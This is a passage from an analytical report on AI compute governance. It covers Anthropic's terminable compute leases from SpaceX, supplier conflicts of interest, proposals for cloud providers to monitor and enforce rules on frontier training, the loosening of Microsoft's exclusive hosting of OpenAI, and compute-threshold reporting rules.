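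Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs, but did not disclose the price. SpaceX reported in its S-1 on May 20 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, 2026), but either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. In the same passage of the S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the sites it was renting out.

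Musk had personally approved Anthropic as a tenant. In posts on X that Willison collected, Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX had already moved its own training out of Colossus 1.

On May 28 Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term, and added that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). The terms were somewhat different in the final prospectus of June 12, which described about 325,000 GPUs across both sites and an initial period of three months, after which either company could give 90 days' notice. Either company could therefore have ended the deal by early November.

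The SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contracts. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX answered that the contracts were ordinary business and that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else. It did not file them, so the public knows the terms from the two companies' summaries.

The companies signed further agreements and amendments through October, and Anthropic described the new terms in its S-1. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Monthly payments would reach about $3.1 billion, roughly two and a half times the June rate, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Separate agreements cover the capacity, and neither company can cancel them during their initial periods. Those periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can end the relevant agreement on 90 days'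 written notice.

The earliest exits would therefore come around April and June 2027, with most of the $120.5 billion unspent. The October terms gave Anthropic security through the winter, but by then it also relied on SpaceX for far more of its capacity.

### What a landlord can do with 90 days' notice

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can give notice without a reason. It could use that right to charge more, take the hardware back, or win other concessions by threatening to give notice.

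Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said on the podcast *All-In* in November that if data center capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the contract and offer Anthropic the same machines at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He expected scarcity because newly elected state governors might end tax breaks for data centers and slow construction. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned for a pause on approving new data centers. Musk replied that the cancellation clause works in both directions and that SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

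Anthropic could not easily pay double, as Palihapitiya had in mind. Twice the full October rate is $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of about $5.7 billion in the third quarter. Its revenue is growing fast, and it might accept a smaller increase, but at double the price it would probably give up some of the machines. SpaceX would then need another customer willing to pay the doubled rate.

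The timing favors SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX can first give notice in January 2027, while Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments after September of that year. Some long-term capacity from Google, Amazon and others will arrive sooner, but Anthropic will still have the fewest alternatives in the spring and summer of 2027, when SpaceX can first act.

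Taking the hardware back would weaken a competitor and give SpaceX more GPUs for Grok. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* interpreted the short lease as a way to keep that option open. Taking the hardware back would also be expensive, since Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 63 percent of SpaceX's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026).

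In late 2026 SpaceX seemed to prefer renting out its compute to using it internally. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk warned engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs and sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine. When news came that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

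A threat would cost SpaceX less than either of these, because it would still collect rent. SpaceX could ask Anthropic to delay a release, drop a public position or share a model on favorable terms. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and Musk has promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). But outsiders would be unlikely to learn of a private request, and a promise on X binds SpaceX much less than a longer contract would.

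The notice clause would be a poor outside check on dangerous training. SpaceX cannot use it to dictate what Anthropic trains or to stop a particular run immediately. Anthropic would have three months after notice to finish the run or move it to another supplier. SpaceX is also a competitor, and might gain as much from stopping a safe model as a dangerous one.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders and rivals

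SpaceX is the only supplier named in the filings with a right to leave on 90 days' notice. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have slower ways to affect Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that these three companies could put their own compute needs first and could learn from its usage how to compete with it. They also distribute Claude to their own cloud customers. A supplier could hurt Anthropic without canceling anything, by delivering new capacity late or promoting its own model more heavily.

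Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic give them little formal power. Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's stock under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5.0 billion under one signed in April. The agreements cap Google's ownership at 14.99 percent and Amazon's at 12 percent, although each company can waive its own cap. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting stock.

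A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Google therefore has no veto at Anthropic like the one it had over DeepMind's independence.

Financing gives the suppliers more influence than their stock does. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but can postpone part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each tied to an increase in compute capacity under the two companies' contracts. These terms reward growth, which is in tension with Anthropic's call for a slowdown in frontier development.

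Amazon also has a strong financial interest in Anthropic's success. At the end of September, it valued its holdings in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon. If Amazon withheld compute to help its own models, it could lose more on those holdings than it gained from reduced competition.

Anthropic has tried to limit the leverage any one chip supplier has over it. It spent years building software that distributes work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Losing one supplier would reduce its capacity but would not shut it down. Using several suppliers makes its operations more complex, partly because it must protect model weights at several hosts.

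Anthropic is the best example of success on rented hardware, but it is trying to depend less on cloud providers. It is moving toward self-provisioning, in which a lab supplies its own compute instead of renting it from an independent provider. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners find the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside them. Forlini reports $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic expects the plan to account for a growing share of its compute investment.

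### The Pentagon and Anthropic's suppliers

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. Such a designation can keep a company's products out of defense contracts. It also put at risk Anthropic's access to the hardware it rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. All four do business with the Pentagon, and they might have cut Anthropic off if they had thought that supplying it endangered that business.

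Suppliers instead agreed to provide Anthropic with more compute. Google signed its current cloud contract with Anthropic in March and expanded it through October, Amazon signed in April, and SpaceX followed in May. Microsoft's minimum rose from $31.4 billion in the September draft of the S-1 to $44.9 billion in the version published in October. The designation may still have left Anthropic with worse terms or put off other suppliers, but it did not stop the company from obtaining more compute.

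An order forbidding defense contractors to supply Anthropic at all would have been more serious, because the company could not have quickly replaced four of its largest suppliers. An integrated firm would be less exposed to such an order, though it would still need chips from a foundry and, in most cases, from Nvidia.

### Owners and renters at the frontier

Begeek reported that Musk acknowledged in July 2026 that Anthropic was in the lead. Such an admission is unusual from a competitor, but Musk also had an interest in praising Anthropic, SpaceX's largest tenant.

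Google was behind at the time despite owning every layer from chip design to products. A lack of hardware is an unlikely explanation, because Google has so much compute. Its neglect of coding probably mattered more, because coding was driving the surge in demand for Claude. Engineers also blamed that neglect for the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google later rejoined Anthropic and OpenAI in the leading group with Gemini 4. Its chips and revenue kept it from running short of money while it was behind, and probably made it easier to recover.

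Even Google, which designs its own chips and runs one of the largest clouds, still needs to rent compute from a competitor. It pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*.

Other companies that own their hardware have done less well. SpaceX has one of the world's largest collections of AI hardware but makes more money from renting it out than from Grok. Meta owns data centers and some of the most popular apps, but its Muse models remain behind Claude. The companies differ in their staff, strategies and starting dates, and there are too few to isolate the effect of ownership, but SpaceX and Meta are good evidence that a company can own the hardware and fail to lead.

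Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, is some months behind the leaders and has far less compute, but its open model Kimi K2.5 was good enough for Cursor's maker to build on. Following is easier than leading because the leaders' products show which abilities are possible and their published research suggests how to build them. Moonshot's record makes it plausible that a lab with modest resources can stay within months of the frontier, though overtaking Anthropic or Google would probably take much more compute.

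### The capital a renter needs

Renting chips lets a new lab avoid spending years designing them and building data centers, but it still requires a great deal of money. Anthropic spent about two dollars on computing for every dollar it earned in the first half of 2025, according to Zinner, so investors had to cover the difference. A year later, its revenue was much larger, and computing costs had fallen to 55 percent of revenue.

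Anthropic's bills have also grown. It has $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments to draw on, much of it from selling shares. A new lab with an equally good model but no customers could not credibly promise such sums, and a supplier would take a large risk by reserving capacity for it.

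Short leases make entry easier because a lab can start without promising a decade of payments. SpaceX also rents compute to Reflection AI, a younger American lab, under a deal that gives either side a similar right to leave. A lab on such terms may pay more for each chip, however, and may have only a few months to find another supplier if the owner wants the machines back.

A newcomer also has to find someone to rent from. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute, and all except Oracle develop their own models. Smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI hardware, often called neoclouds, offer an alternative, but many depend on borrowed money. Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail.

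Musk competes with the neoclouds for tenants, so he has reason to criticize them. But Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in November. It said that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing and may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all if they can't get it. If many such suppliers fail, the next lab that tries to reach the frontier on rented chips will have to rent most of those chips from its competitors.

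## OpenAI, Microsoft and the idea of the cloud provider as a check

SpaceX could use its leases to put commercial pressure on Anthropic. Some researchers want to use the same kind of dependence for a public purpose. A company that rents hardware to a lab could check whether the lab follows the rules and cut off its access if it doesn't. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in detail. OpenAI is a good test case because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025.

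### Four roles for a cloud provider

Governments mostly learn about frontier training from the companies that do it. Heim and colleagues want a second source of information and point out that other industries have one. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious transfers, and airlines keep passenger records and turn away people who break security rules.

Cloud providers would have four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would record who rents their machines and how much, and give this information to the authorities when the law requires it. As verifiers, they would check whether customers are doing what they declared. As enforcers, they would refuse or withdraw computing power.

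Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. A lab asks a cloud provider for a large cluster, a set of linked computers that can work on one task. The provider confirms who the lab is and asks what it plans to run. If the run would exceed the limit, the provider asks for proof of notification before granting access. During the run, it compares its own measurements with the lab's declaration. If they don't match, it asks for an explanation and can report the lab to the regulator. It can also slow the work or cut off access while officials investigate.

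### What a provider can observe

Providers already collect much of the information this would require, because they need it to bill customers and keep the machines working. The table is based on Heim and colleagues' survey of large and small providers.

| Information | What it shows | Whether the customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Often, with false details |
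| Chips ordered and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between computers | Whether the work looks like training | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| How busy each chip is | How much computing the customer did | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is and what it learns from | Providers don't normally see these |

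A customer's order can suggest to a cloud provider that the customer plans to train a frontier model, since few customers want tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast shared network. The provider can then estimate how much computing the customer could do by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the hours of use and the share of that speed the chips are likely to reach. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. The provider's estimate is an upper limit on the size of any single training run, because the customer may have trained several smaller models or served users with some of the chips.

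The provider can look at computing activity to tell these uses apart. A large training run keeps its chips steadily busy, and its computers exchange data with one another in regular patterns but send little to the internet. Software trained to recognize such patterns has reached 95 percent accuracy at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs, but researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

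A cloud provider currently has to look at a customer's confidential code and data to tell what data a model is learning from or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. It can therefore check the size of a training run much better than its safety. Some newer chips have a sealed area that could let a customer prove a specific fact about its work without revealing the rest, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this for large training runs.

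The provider's power to act is similarly crude. The provider can easily close an account or take back a cluster, but it can't stop one particular model without seeing the customer's code. A lab that trains models and serves the public from the same account could lose its products along with its training run, so a provider would be reluctant to act on a suspicion.

A lab might also try to avoid notice by splitting a run among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard, because each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest runs, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part below it. This argument depends on compute continuing to grow at that rate and on the use of many providers being unusual, but a lab may use many openly for ordinary business reasons. To detect a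 split run, someone would have to combine the providers' records, and sharing customer details may expose providers to antitrust claims.

### Know-your-customer rules

Microsoft had already proposed a version of these duties. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), it extended the banking rule "know your customer" to "know your cloud, your customers, and your content." Developers of the most capable models would know which cloud their models run on. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would know the customer's identity. The public would be able to identify AI-generated content by its labels.

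Microsoft also wanted governments to license the data centers that run such models. It could meet licensing requirements more easily than a small cloud company. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme might strengthen the largest providers in the same way.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making some of these checks compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) cites two executive orders, a 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers and the 2023 order on AI. Under the proposal, American cloud providers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also make providers restrict or refuse accounts linked to hacking.

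The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, included in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, would have required cloud providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. The rule would not have covered accounts whose customer and owners were all American, so a cloud provider would not have had to report an American lab's training runs, however large.

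AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on training, but this left in place the 2021 order behind the identity checks.

The Commerce Department has since used chip sales to put pressure on data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center if the supplier knows the center will provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

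The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, counted across linked data centers. Data centers that already serve such companies above that level have 90 days to get a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

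To comply with this rule, a data center operator has to track who owns its customers and how much computing power it provides them. These are the basic tasks of a record keeper in Heim and colleagues' scheme. But the rule depends on the customer's nationality, so it gives a provider no reason to ask what an American lab is training.

### The Deployment Safety Board

While Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive host, the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before release. The board gave each company a say over the other's releases, a check that the cloud provider Heim and colleagues describe would not have.

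In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first said that the tests had not used OpenAI's models, then confirmed that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal.

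Microsoft, the cloud provider, skipped the review by the board it shared with OpenAI. It had the model on its own servers and wanted to improve a product that competed with Google's, so the board depended on Microsoft's willingness to wait. Both companies also stood to gain from an early release, which made the board a weak substitute for outside review. Microsoft did not mention the board when it announced its new agreements with OpenAI in October 2025 and April 2026.

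### How much Microsoft could see

A cloud provider that invests in a lab can learn things about it that it couldn't learn by only renting it computing power. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, a share of revenue or profits, exclusive terms, and rights to be consulted on certain decisions or to control them. The partnerships could also give them sensitive technical and business information. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds.

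Microsoft's license gives it especially deep access to OpenAI's work. According to Microsoft (2025), it has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including their weights and architecture. It also has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models intended only for internal use. These research rights were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first.

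Microsoft could therefore know far more about OpenAI's models than it could learn from chip usage and power bills. But its license to use the technology does not require it to look for dangers or report them. The FTC's staff was concerned with competition and treated access to a lab's secrets as a possible unfair advantage. The same access might help a safety inspector that did not use it to build products.

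### The end of exclusive hosting

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the companies have revised their contract at least three times since the start of 2025. Each revision reduced what Microsoft could observe or stop as OpenAI's host.

Before January 2025, Microsoft could have counted all the compute used in OpenAI's training and cut off any run. That month it gave up exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it new business before going to another provider. Microsoft could no longer be sure of having a complete record of OpenAI's compute, but it would still hear about plans for new capacity in advance.

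In October 2025 Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could now arrange a large cluster elsewhere without offering Microsoft the work first. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI and would probably still have heard about a big project, but it was no longer entitled to advance notice as a supplier.

Under the October agreement, OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to query its models, stayed on Azure, so Microsoft could still see how heavily those companies used it. As an exception, OpenAI could now serve US national security customers on any cloud. OpenAI also gained permission to publish the weights of some models, and no cloud provider can keep a full record of how people use a model once they have downloaded it.

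The same agreement created an outside expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Confirmation by the panel would have ended the companies' revenue sharing and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft did not describe the panel as having any power to stop training or a release.

Under another clause, compute thresholds would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had been reached. The thresholds were set well above the level of the leading systems of the time. A lab had negotiated terms about its cloud provider's training, the reverse of what Heim and colleagues had in mind.

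In April 2026 OpenAI gained the right to offer all its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft is no longer guaranteed a view of OpenAI's API traffic and can no longer interrupt all of it. It remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products still go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to, so it usually gets early notice of a release. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so they no longer depend on the panel's verdict.

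*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had agreements with Amazon and Google by then. It was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave. A regulator would need records from several companies to count all of OpenAI's training compute, and to stop a training run it would have to make sure the lab couldn't continue on another provider's machines.

The practical loss was smaller than this sequence may suggest, because these contracts never required Microsoft to report to the public or the government. A government could easily have added such a duty under exclusive hosting, since one company had all the records. But exclusivity also gave Microsoft a great deal of power over OpenAI, which it could have used for its own purposes. Spreading the work among several hosts protects a lab from pressure by any one of them, but it makes outside control harder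 to organize.

### What happens when a lab supplies its own compute

On the day Microsoft gave up exclusivity, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centers in the United States over four years. Oracle runs the computing at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, although people often describe the Stargate data centers as OpenAI's own. OpenAI therefore still had an outside host after moving work there from Microsoft.

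An outside host sees less as a lab takes over more of the work. Some customers rent "bare metal" and run all the software on the machines themselves. The provider still controls the network and can measure the traffic on it. Under a plan like Anthropic Direct, the partner that manages the building may know little more than how much electricity the machines draw. It could cut the power, but it would have trouble telling a training run from heavy use of the lab's chatbot.

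If the lab owns the data center and runs everything in it, the main outsiders left are the companies that sell it chips and electricity. Their records can show how much computing the lab can do, but little about how the lab uses it. Researchers have identified types of computing jobs from power use alone, though this would be much harder with a utility's meter that covers a whole data center.

When an AI developer owns its data centers, as Google does, the cloud provider that is supposed to report violations is part of the company that might commit them. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules even to usage a company calls internal, and they suggest direct inspections by a regulator, protection for whistleblowers, and rules like those for corporations that own banks. All of these require people outside the company to do work that an independent cloud provider could have done from its existing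 records.

### Two customers that lost their cloud

Cloud providers do sometimes cut customers off. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence, and it had sent the company dozens of examples. Parler sued, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host.

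In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. A Microsoft review in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft then checked its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found support for parts of the report. By then the unit had reportedly begun moving the data to another provider.

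These cases show that a provider can act quickly, without a court order, against a customer that objects. In both, the key evidence came from outside the data center. Anyone could read Parler's posts, and journalists had sources who knew about the recordings. A dangerous training run would leave no public posts, and the provider could not tell from its usage records that the run was dangerous. Both customers could also move elsewhere, although Parler had much more trouble.

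### A provider that depends on its customer

Parler and the Israeli unit brought in very little of their providers' income. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, says Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and estimates that this was about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than Xbox brought in. Microsoft also valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion in October 2025. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose a large customer and much of the value of that investment.

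Heim and colleagues recognize that when a provider and a lab have close financial ties, both profit from rapid progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Microsoft's behavior in November 2023 supports this concern. It offered jobs to Sam Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him, which made the staff's threat to leave credible and helped defeat the board that had dismissed him.

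A large stake also gives Microsoft a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin OpenAI. But that reason is weakest when a risk is uncertain and a competitor is about to release something, which is when a check would be most useful.

Microsoft is becoming less dependent on OpenAI. It has invested in Anthropic and Mistral, and in June 2026 it released seven models of its own. This creates another conflict of interest, because stopping OpenAI's training would now also help Microsoft's products. OpenAI's newer hosts have similar conflicts. Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, but it also competes with OpenAI and owns part of Anthropic. Oracle has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI to protect.

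Legal duties could change these incentives. Banks also make money from the customers they report, but they report them because the law punishes banks that don't. If every cloud provider had to file the same reports, a lab could not avoid them by switching providers, and no provider would lose business by being stricter. Heim and colleagues also propose spot checks on providers, licenses that a dishonest provider could lose, and limits on the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude. They suggest making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, as the November 2026 rule does for export control. A cloud provider that couldn't buy new chips would lose far more revenue than it gets from one customer.

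Such duties would work best for facts that a provider can measure and an inspector can check later, such as who rented a cluster and how much computing they did. The threat of a fine could get a provider to report these facts honestly even if it has a stake in its customer. That provider would still be a poor judge of whether a model is safe enough to release, because this requires both access to the model and a willingness to delay it. Microsoft had access in 2022 but went ahead with its test in India.

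## Regulating AI by computing power when few firms own it

Cloud providers can report how many chips a customer rented and for how long. The first US rule on frontier training, an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, relied on such figures. It required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and computing clusters. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but state law still uses its main threshold.

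### The 2023 reporting rule

A company had to report training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The order also applied to any computing cluster in a single data center that could in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and had machines connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

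Developers had to describe their training plans, protections against theft of the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a cluster above the hardware threshold had to report its location and computing power. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense.

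Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the threshold for models was about five times the largest known training run. The order's numbers were provisional, and it required the Commerce Department to keep them up to date.

The department began collecting information in early 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting schedule. This rule was separate from its January proposal on foreign cloud customers. Every quarter, companies would report whether they had crossed a threshold or expected to within six months. The department would then send them questions, and they would have 30 days to answer. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report. The rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

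Congress has not passed a general reporting law in its place. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for federal legislation on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have acted instead, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers their laws. California's law, SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts the computing used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

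The federal government can also act against a particular model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A measure against a named model does not need a compute threshold, but it comes after the company has trained the model.

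### How long a threshold run takes

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 percent of that speed.

- Top speed of the cluster: 100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second
- Actual speed: 0.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second
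- Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup>: 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 H100s for 90 days implies about half as much useful work from each chip.

The cluster in this example is exactly at the order's hardware threshold, so the smallest reportable cluster could train a reportable model in about a month. With 25,000 chips, the same run would take about 116 days. The developer would still have to report it, but the owner would not have to report the cluster, so the government would have no second report to compare with the developer's.

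The order did not distinguish between kinds of operation. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster of just over 50,000 H100s could cross the hardware threshold. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic can also reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about half the time.

### Why compute looked governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published four months after the order, makes the fullest case for this approach. It starts from a difference between the inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost and without taking them from anyone else, but chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

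They argue that four properties make compute a good point of control. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable, meaning that someone can deny a user access to the chips. It is also quantifiable, since a regulator can count chips and operations, and its supply chain is concentrated.

A company would have trouble hiding a threshold cluster from the local utility because the cluster would use so much electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and drew about 1.9 gigawatts, as much as 1.5 million average American homes. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would use as much electricity as about 86,000 homes.

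Sastry and colleagues write that governments could use this control to see who is building advanced AI, steer compute toward some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by withholding compute. The 2023 order used only the first of these. The paper's 19 authors, several of them at OpenAI, disagree about which measures would be desirable. They warn that compute rules could expose business secrets and centralize power. They also list better algorithms among the threats to the approach, since these let a developer get the same result with less compute.

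### Who owns the accelerators and who uses them

Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google held the most, followed by Microsoft with the equivalent of just under 3.5 million H100s, Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with just over 1 million.

This concentration is the best argument that compute rules are practical. A regulator with inspectors at five companies could monitor most of the hardware capable of training a frontier model. All five are American, so one government could regulate them without a treaty. They also have large legal departments, publish their accounts, and have much to lose from filing a false report.

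However, the owners outside the top five, who had the remaining 29 percent, probably held more than 3 million H100 equivalents, enough for over thirty clusters of 100,000. This estimate is based on OpenAI's 1.7 million being at most about 15 percent of the world total. Chinese companies, which American inspectors could not easily visit, owned about a sixth of the hardware outside the top five.

Ownership figures also don't show who is training what. In September 2026 Epoch AI published its first estimates of how much compute five leading labs use for research, training and serving customers. It combined the labs' disclosures of electrical power with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. The last column divides the high estimate by the low one to give a rough measure of each figure's uncertainty.

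| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The estimates are least certain for the labs inside Google and Meta because, as Epoch AI explains, outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips among the lab, cloud customers and other AI work. The most certain estimate is for xAI, even though it also used hardware that its own company controlled. It bought Nvidia chips and ran them in a few well-known data centers, and in 2025 it had not yet begun renting them to Anthropic. Owning the hardware therefore doesn't by itself hide how much computing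 a lab uses. Outsiders have the most trouble estimating this when a company spreads many kinds of work over one enormous fleet of chips and publishes no breakdown.

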